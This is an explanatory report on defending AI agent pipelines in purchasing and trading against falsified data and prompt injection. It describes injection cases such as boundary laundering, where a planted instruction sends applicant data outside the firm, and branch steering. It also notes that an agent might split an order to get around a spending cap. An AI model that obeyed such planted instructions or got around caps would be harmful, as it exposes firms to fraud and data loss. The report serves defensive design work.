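Recording provenance can help keep a supplier's claim from turning into the buyer's finding. The compliance agent would pass on the certification's expiry date, the source file, and the status "stated by supplier, not confirmed", rather than just "Supplier B: certified". Reid and colleagues recommend marking which shared files agents generated and which ones someone has verified. They also suggest logging what each agent inferred from its input, which would help an investigator find the step where a claim changed.

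Such labels are easy to lose. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work, including *Facts Without Rules* (2026), in which summaries kept the facts but dropped the markers that restricted their use. In that work, a typed schema didn't reliably do better than free text. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines how a summary can turn an instruction to stop into a caveat, and reports some weakening even when the summary kept its original structure. For example, "Do not order until the issuer confirms the certificate" could become "certificate confirmation pending", which a scoring agent may treat as a minor detail.

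A status therefore works best when ordinary code acts on it. For example, the program that issues purchase orders can reject any order with an unconfirmed certificate, however the writing agent phrased the caveat.

A provenance record can be complete and accurate even when the source document is forged. It would correctly show that the expiry date came from page 2 of Supplier B's file, that the extraction agent copied it exactly, and that nobody changed it afterwards. Because the record traces the date to Supplier B, the buyer knows to check whether anyone else can confirm it.

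### Comparing the claim with something outside the chain

Re-reading the original document is the natural check for honest mistakes, such as taking a price from a draft quote or recording a target bonus as a payment. The checker should read the relevant passage, not another agent's summary of it. Because the document may contain planted instructions, the safest checker is a program, or an agent that can only report a match or a mismatch.

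Yu and colleagues used their model to find the agent whose work had deteriorated most, then gave that agent passages retrieved for the original question. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and token use by 16%. They compared this method with no retrieval at all, so some of the gain may come from the evidence itself rather than from the choice of agent. Their questions also resembled encyclopedia questions, for which good evidence is easy to find.

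Recomputing in code is a good way to check landed costs, growth rates and totals. Code is also better than a language model at checking a decision against explicit conditions. In Chen and colleagues' study, a program flagged 78.7% of 61 bad decisions by Qwen3-8B, while a language model flagged 59.0% of the same decisions. The program's misses came from its list of requirements, and it missed none when the researchers supplied a correct list. Recomputing a total also depends on correct inputs. If a pump's price is falsely given as $400, a program will still confirm a total of $12,000 for 30 pumps.

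Detecting falsified data requires a second source that doesn't derive from the first. The second source is independent if it would disagree when the first is false. Two trade websites that repeat Supplier B's press release would still agree with it if it were false, so they count as one source. The certificate issuer's own register probably wouldn't agree with a false certificate, provided the buyer finds the register without following a link in the supplier's file. To check a changed bank account, the buyer can call a number it already had. The trading experiments also support using independent sources, since the designs least affected by the false posts gave part of the decision to agents that had never read them.

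Some facts, such as the price of a custom part, have no such source, although earlier orders for similar parts can show whether a quote is plausible. A register can also be wrong if the supplier deceived the issuer.

Using a different model as the checker is easier to arrange but weaker, because different models often make the same errors. It is still better than asking an agent to check itself. In Xie and colleagues' tests, self-review prevented infection in only 1–19% of runs when the false claim looked like policy or a security warning. Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the agents' answers from one another during the first round and varying the order in which they contribute, so that the first answer doesn't anchor the rest.

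### Withdrawing what agents built on a false claim

Suppose a buyer discovers that the $400 pump price was false and the real price is $620. The landed cost, the ranking, the draft order and the written justification all depend on the old figure, so correcting the price field alone does not fix them. A rollback returns the pipeline to its last state before the false price entered and repeats the later steps without it.

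To repeat only the work affected by an error, the firm needs saved checkpoints, which Reid and colleagues recommend for long tasks, and a record of which results depend on which claims. Without that record, it must either repeat everything or guess what to repeat. It must also remove the false price list first, because the same agent reading it again will probably extract the same $400 price.

Rollback can undo changes to the firm's own records, such as a ranking or a draft order, but it can't recall goods that a supplier has shipped or money that has left the bank. A delay between approval and payment gives the firm a chance to stop the payment if it finds an error after approval.

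### Rerunning the award without each unverified item

No firm can find a second source for everything, so it helps to know which unverified items could change the decision. A program can find them by removing one item at a time and re-ranking the suppliers each time. The following example illustrates this check, which has not been tested as a control.

In the earlier contest, price counts for 50% of the score, delivery for 20% and compliance for 30%. Supplier A scores 78, and the buyer has confirmed all of A's information. Supplier B scores 87, but only B's own claims support three of the items behind that score. B's compliance score falls from 90 to 40 without the certificate, its delivery score from 75 to 45 without its delivery promise, and its price score from 90 to 80 without a promised volume discount.

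| Removed from B's bid | B's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87 | B |
| Certificate | 72 | A |
| Delivery promise | 81 | B |
| Volume discount | 82 | B |
| Delivery promise and volume discount | 76 | A |

The award rests on the certificate, so that is the document to confirm with the issuer before anyone signs. The other two items decide the result only when taken together. If both came from the same sales email, one dishonest sender could have falsified both. The program should therefore also remove all the items from each source together, which requires a good provenance record.

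The losing bids need the same treatment. If an unverified complaint had lowered A's score, removing it might make A the winner.

The result depends on what replaces a missing item. Here, a supplier with no valid certificate gets a compliance score of 40. A higher substitute score, such as the average of all suppliers, could hide B's dependence on the document. The scoring should also be a fixed formula in code. If a language model ranks the suppliers, the winner may change between runs by chance, and the firm would have to repeat the original ranking several times to tell whether the missing item caused a change.

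The test doesn't show whether the certificate is genuine, and many honest awards will also depend on a single document. It also misses anything that doesn't affect the ranking, such as the supplier's bank account number.

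## How can limits on authority contain an agent that has been deceived?

A good enough forgery can get past every check a firm can afford, so the firm also needs to limit what an agent can do after it accepts a false claim. Some of these limits come from new ways of building agents. Others, such as spending caps and approved-supplier lists, are ordinary financial controls that don't depend on an agent's judgement.

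### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can reliably resist planted instructions while they depend on current language models. They propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this rule to some degree:

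| Design | How it works | Example in purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A chatbot that opens the order-status page |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Read the quote, then email the buyer |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as a number | One reader per quote, each returning a price |
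| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | The planner handles "B's price" without seeing it |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, which then runs on the outside data | A program that ranks quotes and drafts an order |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | A customer can't talk a sales chatbot into a discount |

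The map-reduce design suits comparing quotes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to job applications, where an applicant can use a dishonest résumé to improve their own ranking but can't use it to make the model reject the other candidates. Similarly, Supplier B could exaggerate its merits in its file but couldn't lower Supplier A's score.

The best-known "code, then execute" system is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a Python program to do the task. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from the untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and refuses any tool call that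 breaks the firm's policy on which values may go where.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) distinguishes two protections in CaMeL. Splitting the work between two models keeps an attacker from choosing the agent's actions, and labelling each value with its source keeps untrusted values out of sensitive actions.

### Buying 30 pumps with a fixed program

Suppose a buyer asks for 30 certified pumps at the lowest cost from Supplier A or Supplier B. A charges $600 per pump and B charges $620, but someone has changed the price on B's list to $400.

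| Step | What carries it out | What B's file can change |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program | Planning model | Nothing |
| Fetch both quotes | Program | Nothing |
| Extract prices and certificate dates | Reading model | B's price and date |
| Calculate the costs | Program | B's total |
| Choose the cheapest certified supplier | Program | The winner |
| Draft the order | Program | The supplier and price, but not the quantity |

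If B's file also contains an instruction to order 300 pumps, the planning model never receives it, so the quantity in the program stays at 30. The reading model might follow the instruction, but the worst it can do is return a wrong price or date.

The false price affects the order without any planted instruction. The program calculates a total of $12,000 for B and $18,000 for A, then drafts an order to B, as the plan requires. The central limit of these designs is that they stop planted instructions from determining the action, but still let a false price into the calculation as data.

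False data can also determine which of the planned steps the program takes. For example, a forged certificate sends it down the branch for certified suppliers. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They disguised advertisements as cookie notices, so that an agent following its plan to close such notices went to the attacker's website.

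Policies on where values may come from can block some falsified data. A payment never needs a bank account number from a supplier's latest file, so the interpreter can use only the number in the firm's own supplier register. But a quoted price has to come from the supplier, and a policy that blocked it would stop the purchase. Peters-Gill et al. and Foerster et al. both tested without such policies, so their results don't show how much the policies would help.

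The labels can also be wrong. Peters-Gill and colleagues relay a finding from *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a value's dependence on untrusted data when the program skips a branch. Suppose a program sets "hold the order" to "no", then changes it to "yes" if the certificate has expired. A forged date makes the program skip the change. The "no" may then keep its trusted label, even though it depends on the supplier's file.

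The design also assumes that the buyer's initial request is safe, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists among the design's gaps. An employee who pastes a supplier's email into the request gives the planner the untrusted text that the design is meant to keep from it. A similar problem arises when an agent saves a result from one request and uses it in another. *SPA* (2026) keeps the labels on saved results and hides the results' contents from the planner, so a price that the agent saves on Monday is still marked as untrusted on Thursday.

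### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues show that a team of protected agents can still be unsafe. They built a team with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. A user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained an instruction to also send the data to an outside address.

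The first two agents handled the database text as untrusted data, and their programs didn't change. The orchestrator then put its summary into the request it wrote for the notification agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction as trusted text and added an email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Any orchestrator that writes prompts from earlier results, like the one simulated at SAP, runs the same risk.

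The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a plain-language instruction and any values that came from tools. The receiving agent's planner sees only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. An orchestrator could write "draft an order for the chosen supplier at the stated price" and pass the supplier's name and price separately.

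They tested this on MultiAgentDojo, which splits the tools from an existing single-agent benchmark among several sub-agents. Each model faced 949 attacks in each setup:

| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent protected separately | Handoffs protected too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
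| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The 12.9% average comes almost entirely from two older models. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed, citing a large public competition in which attackers got past every leading model tested at least once.

The difference between 0.2% and 0% is about nine attacks out of 4,745. That alone would be weak evidence for protecting the handoffs, but all of them used boundary laundering, and the benchmark's attacks were originally written for single agents. The researchers also prove that any such team with at least one untrusted source can receive a request that lets outside text change its actions. The proof assumes that users can ask the agents to use their tools in any combination. A team with a narrower job might never receive such a request,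 but its designer would have to show that.

### What the separation costs

The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and protecting the handoffs lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Together, those losses mean about 14 more failures in every 100 tasks, though Peters-Gill and colleagues call the reduction modest.

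Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If the database agent couldn't find records for the requested machine or period, it sometimes returned records for a similar one, and the orchestrator's program used them anyway. Similarly, a purchasing agent that can't find this year's price might return last year's, and the program would use it unless it also checked the year. A design that blocks planted instructions can therefore make some accidental errors harder to catch.

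The planner also can't respond to legitimate instructions from outside. If a supplier asks buyers to complete a form before it gives a quote, a program written in advance may have no step for that.

These problems are worse when an agent has to use web pages and desktop software. Foerster and colleagues' planner had to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and unfamiliar screens, so its programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for an ordinary tool-use benchmark. The strongest models retained at most 57% of their usual performance. A buyer whose suppliers accept orders only through their websites would probably lose much more performance than one whose systems exchange data directly.

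CaMeL's extra computation matters less. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended GPT-4o agent on the median task. It is also slower because it has to write a program, sometimes rewrite it after an error, and make extra calls to the reading model (*ToolFence*, 2026). This delay is usually acceptable for a purchase order but may not be for a trade.

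### Permissions that narrow at each handoff

A deceived agent can misuse only the permissions it has. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends giving each agent a narrow task and only the tools it needs. It also recommends that each tool check its own inputs, for example against a list of allowed values, because an agent may ignore the limits in its prompt.

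Each agent should pass on only the authority that the next one needs. Suppose a manager authorises an orchestrator to spend $20,000 on pumps. The orchestrator could authorise the purchasing agent to order up to 30 pumps from A or B, at no more than $620 each, until Friday. The catalogue agent would receive permission only to read product listings.

Each request has to include these permissions. In the earlier confused-deputy example, the order for 30 pumps would have passed a check of the purchasing agent's own permissions but failed a check of the permissions attached to the request, because the request came from the catalogue agent, which had no right to buy anything. This may be why limiting each agent's tools did not reduce attacks through agent messages in Paul and Nandy's test.

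*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems in which people write detailed rules to limit what an agent may do, and others in which a language model derives the rules from the user's request. Using a model saves work, but a rule that is too broad will permit some of the actions it was supposed to prevent. For spending limits, a few fixed fields that a manager fills in are probably safer.

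The payment system should check these permissions again just before it sends money. In Reid and colleagues' server-hardware example, the agent checked its limit only once and missed a manager's correction. If the payment system had looked up the current limit, it would have blocked the payment, but the buyer might already have been bound by the contract. The agent should therefore also repeat the check before it accepts the deal.

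### Signed mandates for each purchase

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, lets people outside the buyer's company check an agent's authority. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026.

AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy certain items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. The seller signs the finished basket, and both mandates include a hash of it, a short code that changes if anything in the basket changes. A payment mandate for one basket therefore won't work for another.

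If the user is present, they approve the finished basket on a trusted screen that doesn't rely on a language model. If not, the user sets limits on the purchase in advance by signing an open mandate. The agent later uses its own key to sign a closed mandate for one basket. The seller and the payment companies then use ordinary code to check that the closed mandate stays within the open mandate's limits.

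The open mandate for the pumps might allow the agent to buy up to 30 units from A or B until Friday, for no more than $18,600 in total. A deceived agent couldn't use it to order 300 pumps or pay Supplier C, but it could still choose B because of a forged certificate, and every signature would be valid.

The false $400 price, by contrast, leads the agent to buy from B even though A would have been cheaper. The basket that B signs lists the $620 it will actually charge, but that is within the limit, so the purchase goes through. A program could catch this by comparing the signed price with the price the agent used in its ranking, but the mandate doesn't require that comparison.

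*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about version 0.2 in general. Catalogue data, tool results and messages between agents shape a purchase before anyone signs it, so valid signatures don't show that the purchase reflects what the user wanted. The researchers listed 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated all eight on a system they built, since no complete public deployment was available. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but not how common they would be.

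The specification seems to rely on the wrong party to stop a shopping agent from making several purchases with the same authority. It requires the agent itself not to present another open mandate unless the previous one has been rejected, but it also treats the agent as a potential attacker. Aviv and colleagues' security requirements assign the job to the companies that check the mandates. These companies must accept each closed mandate only once, and allow repeated purchases under an open mandate only if its terms permit them and the running total stays within budget. If an agent can use several payment companies, those companies would also need to share that total.

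Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. A firm that wants its orchestrator to give a purchasing agent a smaller budget has to enforce that limit in its own software. The firm can do this alone, whereas AP2 works only if sellers and payment companies take part.

### Older financial controls, enforced in code

Companies were limiting the damage from deceived employees long before they used AI agents, and most of their controls can run as ordinary software outside the model:

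- Separation of duties means that no one person or agent can both change a supplier's details and approve a payment to it.
- Three-way matching compares the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the invoice.
- A call-back confirms a change of bank details through a phone number the firm already had.
- An approved-supplier list limits whom the firm can pay, and a spending cap limits how much.
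- Pre-trade limits reject orders that are too large, too far from the market price, or would create too large a holding.

These controls work very differently against a false bank account, a false certificate and a false market story:

| Control | False bank account | False certificate | False market story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Helps if the second agent checks independently | Helps if the second agent contacts the issuer | Helps if the second agent uses other sources |
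| Three-way matching | Misses it | Misses it, unless staff test the goods on arrival | Doesn't apply |
| Call-back | Catches it | Catches it if the buyer calls the issuer | Usually too slow |
| Approved list | Catches it if the list includes account numbers | Misses it if the certificate got the supplier onto the list | Blocks unlisted assets only |
| Spending cap | Limits the loss | Limits the order, but not the harm from unsafe goods | Limits the purchase |
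| Pre-trade limits | Don't apply | Don't apply | Limit the trade, but don't detect the story |

Three-way matching is good at catching wrong quantities. If the firm orders 30 pumps at $620, receives 28 and gets an invoice for 30, the program can approve $17,360 and hold back $1,240. Matching can also catch the false $400 price if B's invoice lists $620, though only after the pumps arrive. But an invoice can match on quantity and price and still have a false account number.

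Separation of duties requires agents to have separate evidence as well as separate logins. If two agents read the same forged form, the firm would be no better protected than Baltimore was by its three approvals.

A false certificate is the hardest of the three to contain, because the harm may have little to do with the price. An unsafe $620 pump could flood a factory, and a spending cap doesn't limit that loss. The firm therefore needs to confirm the certificate with its issuer or test the pump before using it.

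For trading, limits belong in the software that sends orders to the broker. The trading experiments showed that an agent acting as risk manager can fall for a forged override, but this software can apply a numerical limit without reading any messages. Suppose a fund has $100,000 and no single holding may exceed $5,000. If a false story leads its agents to buy a stock that then falls by 20%, the fund loses at most $1,000. Without the limit, the agents could have bought $50,000 of the stock and lost $10,000.

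The limit has to cover the whole holding, since ten orders of $5,000 would otherwise have the same effect as one of $50,000. It does not protect the fund when false bad news leads an agent to sell shares the fund already owns. A limit on sales would help, but it could keep the fund from selling a falling share when the bad news is true.

### How small payments get around a spending cap

A cap of $5,000 per payment limits the loss from any one payment, but not from a series of them. If a deceived agent makes *n* payments to a thief, the greatest possible loss is

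loss with a cap per payment = *n* × cap per payment

A cumulative cap sets a second limit on the total for a day or a month:

loss with both caps = the smaller of (*n* × cap per payment) and the cumulative cap

Suppose a thief changes a supplier's bank details and submits ten false invoices a day for $4,900 each, and nobody notices for 20 working days.

| Limits in force | Payments that go through | Loss |
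|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per payment | 200 | $980,000 |
| Also $20,000 per day | 80 | $392,000 |
| Also $50,000 per month | 10 | $49,000 |

The cap per payment stops none of these invoices. The daily cap lets four through each day, and the monthly cap stops the fraud after ten. If the firm takes two months to notice, the monthly cap resets once and the loss doubles, so the monthly cap only gives someone time to find the problem.

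How well a cap works also depends on how the software counts payments. If the daily cap resets at midnight, an agent can pay $19,600 just before and another $19,600 just after. Counting payments over the previous 24 hours prevents this. If five agents each have their own daily cap of $20,000, together they can send $98,000 a day to the same account. The firm therefore needs to cap the total paid to each recipient's account and the total paid by all its agents combined.

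Agents that work at the same time can also overspend by accident. If $5,000 remains in the budget and two agents check it at the same moment, each may conclude that it can pay $4,900, and the two payments together would exceed the remaining budget by $4,800. To prevent this, the payment system has to reserve the money for one agent before it answers the other.

Low caps also block legitimate purchases. The $18,600 pump order exceeds the $5,000 cap, and an agent trying to complete it might split it into four smaller orders even with no attacker involved. Raising the general cap to $20,000 would allow the order but also let a thief take four times as much in a single payment. A safer option is a separate allowance for this order that names the supplier, the account and the maximum amount, and expires after one payment.

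## What can human approval and audit catch, and who answers for the loss?

Many companies have a person approve what their agents propose before any money moves. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Unlike a spending limit, an approver can refuse an order that breaks no rule, but will probably do so only if something on the screen looks wrong.

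### What the approver sees

Suppose the false $400 price for Supplier B's $620 pump has reached a draft order for 20 pumps. The approver's screen shows a total of $8,000, B's lead over the next supplier and a paragraph explaining the choice. All three follow from the false price, so they are consistent with each other, and reading them more carefully won't expose the error. The approver needs information from outside the pipeline, such as the last invoice for the same pump.

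Some approval screens show even less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of incidents with agents that work on computer files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do, with some reports in both groups. A procurement prompt with only the text "Approve order 4471?" would be unclear in the same way.

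*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing users what an action will do and whether they can reverse it. For the pumps, the screen could show the $400 next to the last price paid and mark the certificate as the supplier's own claim. This may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned a review screen to state the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

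An attacker can also target the approver. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind in which researchers anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### How often people miss an agent's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. An approver makes an error of commission by approving the wrong supplier because an agent recommended it, and an error of omission by overlooking a changed bank account because no agent mentioned it.

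*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest experiment to an approval queue. The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved actions one at a time, a second had a model review them, and a third set standing rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

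The published results imply that the first group blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions, the model about 54% and the group with standing rules about 40%. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once setup was included. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved many actions they should have refused, including 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show why people with fewer prompts approved more of them.

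People may also stay alert only briefly after a failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants reviewed an agent's work that sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign of trouble. They fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the task came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the drop is worrying for a queue in which most orders are correct. Participants who missed a defect often remained highly confident, even after seeing how the previous round had turned out.

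The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. An approval screen with a one-click "approve" button and a long form for rejections gives reviewers the same incentive to let errors through.

Professional approvers may do better than these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had tested experts on tasks from their own work, and similar studies that did find the bias reported much weaker effects. Many of the others used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer. A buyer who has to explain a bad order to the factory has more reason to check closely, but may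 check less closely after reviewing many orders in a day.

Having people decide before they see the machine's advice reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification before receiving advice. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. A purchase approver could similarly choose a supplier from the quotes before seeing the agents' ranking. But this takes much longer than approving a summary, and a false quote could still mislead the approver.

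### 400 hours of checking a month

Suppose a company issues 2,000 purchase orders a month, worth $3.35 million in total. A reviewer needs 12 minutes to check an order properly by opening the quote, confirming the certificate and comparing the bank details. Checking every order this way would take 400 hours a month, which is more than three reviewers could do at 120 hours each. Spending one minute on each order's summary would take only 33 hours, but the reviewer would see only what the pipeline wrote.

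The company could instead check only the orders that are large or hard to reverse, such as custom parts and payments to new accounts:

| Orders | Number | Total value | Time to check | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10,000 | 60 | $1,500,000 | 12 hours | Yes |
| $10,000 or less, hard to reverse | 160 | $290,000 | 32 hours | Yes |
| $10,000 or less, easy to reverse | 1,780 | $1,560,000 | 356 hours | No |

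This reduces the work to 44 hours, a saving of 89%, but nobody reads orders that make up 47% of the spending.

A false price can also keep an order out of the review queue. At the true price, the 20 pumps would cost $12,400 and go to a reviewer. At the false price, they appear to cost $8,000, and if B accepts returns, the order goes through without review. The routing program should use an independent estimate of the order's value, such as one based on the last price paid, and send the order to a person if its price differs greatly from that estimate. An order also stops being easy to reverse when the return period ends.

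A random sample gives every unread order some chance of a check. Sampling 5% of the 1,780 orders adds about 18 hours. If a fraud affects ten of them each month, the chance that at least one appears in the sample is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Over three months, with 30 affected orders, the chance of catching the fraud rises to 79%. If reviewers recognise it only 60% of the time when they see it, that chance falls to about 60%.

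*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payments under SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and shows why AI flags don't replace ordinary review, which can find errors the AI never flags. In the simulation, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their target when the AI flagged every error it was assumed able to detect. Adding ordinary review brought 25 to their target even when the AI flagged only 60% of those errors.

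A system's accuracy doesn't determine how much human review it needs. Wang and colleagues compared two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At 2,000 orders a month and 12 minutes per review, that difference would add about 38 hours of work a month.

Reviewers also have to answer the agents' questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models several purchasing agents that share one manager. The best question to answer next depends on all the questions waiting, so ranking each agent's request separately doesn't work. In simulations, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18–31% compared with common rules for when to ask. But the model assumes that the manager's answers are always correct, so it can't show what happens when a full queue makes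 the manager careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that most developers considered it demanding to supervise agents, even when their own workload fell, and advises managers to count supervision as work.

### Planting known errors in the queue

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some it knows are wrong among the orders they review. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

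A planted error should enter at the start of the pipeline. If the tester runs a false price list through a copy of the pipeline, the agents will produce a consistent summary, as they would in a real fraud. Changing only the price in the final summary would make it disagree with the total and the explanation, and the reviewer may notice the contradiction. The payment system needs its own list of the planted orders so that it blocks them even if a reviewer approves them.

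*Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a useful design for testing reviewers of financial reports. Its test briefs give revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Each draft is either correct or contains one wrong figure, which may come from an old period, another company, swapped digits or the wrong numerator. An ordinary program scores the corrected brief against the right answers. The reviewer was an AI model, but the same drafts could test people. A procurement version might include a draft quote, an expired certificate and a changed bank account.

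Suppose reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70%, and also find 14 real ones in the same orders. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 20 real errors (14 ÷ 0.7), and reviewers missed about six. With only 40 planted errors, the catch rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the number of real errors could plausibly be from 17 to 25. The test doesn't measure errors in orders that never reach a reviewer.

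Frequent tests can also make reviewers look better than they are. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that reviewers briefly pay more attention after learning they missed an error, which could raise their score if the next test comes soon afterward. Spacing the tests irregularly and reporting results later would reduce this effect.

### Which agent caused the failure?

When a bad payment gets through, the company needs to know where it went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution, and they test a method by giving it the log of a failed run and checking whether it identifies the agent and step that caused the failure. The first widely used benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the best early methods found the right step in 25.5% of runs in one part of the benchmark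 and 8.8% in the other.

Later methods do better. Zhang et al. (2026), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model that beat much larger general-purpose models on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, first map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps forwards and backwards. Their best results appear below with those from a second benchmark, TraceElephant, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built from 220 failed runs:

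| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, a sample | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| TraceElephant, full logs | Agent that searches the log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | Agent that searches the log | 54% | 17% |

*Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 runs in which researchers replayed a successful run up to a certain point and then injected an error. A model simply given the whole log identified the faulty step in 68–72% of the sampled Pro runs but only 15–18% of the original Who&When runs. Injected errors may be much easier to find than natural ones, which is a reason for caution about high scores on this and other planted-error tests.

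A method can score well on some benchmarks without reading the log. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, always blaming the last step was right 67–96% of the time. In most of their failed customer-service runs, the agent gave up, and the step where it did so was labeled as the error. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reports that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early, so this shortcut probably doesn't explain the results there.

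The benchmarks also differ in how they define the cause of a failure. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Under the TraceElephant definition, the blame moves to a later agent if that agent was supposed to catch the error and didn't. For a misread cost in a financial report, the researcher agent would be at fault under the first definition, and a reviewer agent assigned to check the cost would be at fault under the second.

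Falsified data makes the answer even less clear. With the $400 pump price, every agent did its own step correctly. The loss began with the person who changed the list, and the pipeline lacked a check that the designer may never have assigned to any agent. An attribution method that has to select one agent will therefore select one that did its step correctly.

### What a log must hold

In the TraceElephant results, removing the agents' inputs and the system description from the logs cut the share of correctly identified steps from 30% to 17%. Chen and colleagues also judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, which record only outputs. If a purchasing log recorded only outputs, an investigator couldn't tell whether the compliance agent's "certified" came from a register or from Supplier B's own file.

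To rebuild one purchase, a company would need at least these records:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The supplier's file as it arrived, with the sender and time | Was the price false before any agent read it? |
| Each agent's full input and output | Where did the false price enter the agents' work, and who passed it on? |
| Each tool call, with its inputs, result and any error | Did the certificate lookup run, and what did it return? |
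| Model versions, instructions and permissions at the time | Did the agent have authority to do this? |
| The screen the approver saw, the decision and the time | Could the approver have noticed? |
| The order, delivery record, invoice and account paid | Where did the money go? |

For a trade, the log also needs the news articles as the agents retrieved them, the market prices at that moment and the trading limits in force. A link isn't enough, because the publisher may later correct or delete the article.

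Running the pipeline again can't replace these records, because a language model can give a different answer the second time. Reruns do help test a suspected cause, and on TraceElephant they raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3%. The company should also store the log where the agents can't change it.

### Who answers for a bad trade or payment

Financial firms can't transfer their regulatory duties to an agent. But few of the relevant texts were written with agents in mind, and many are guidance that isn't binding on its own.

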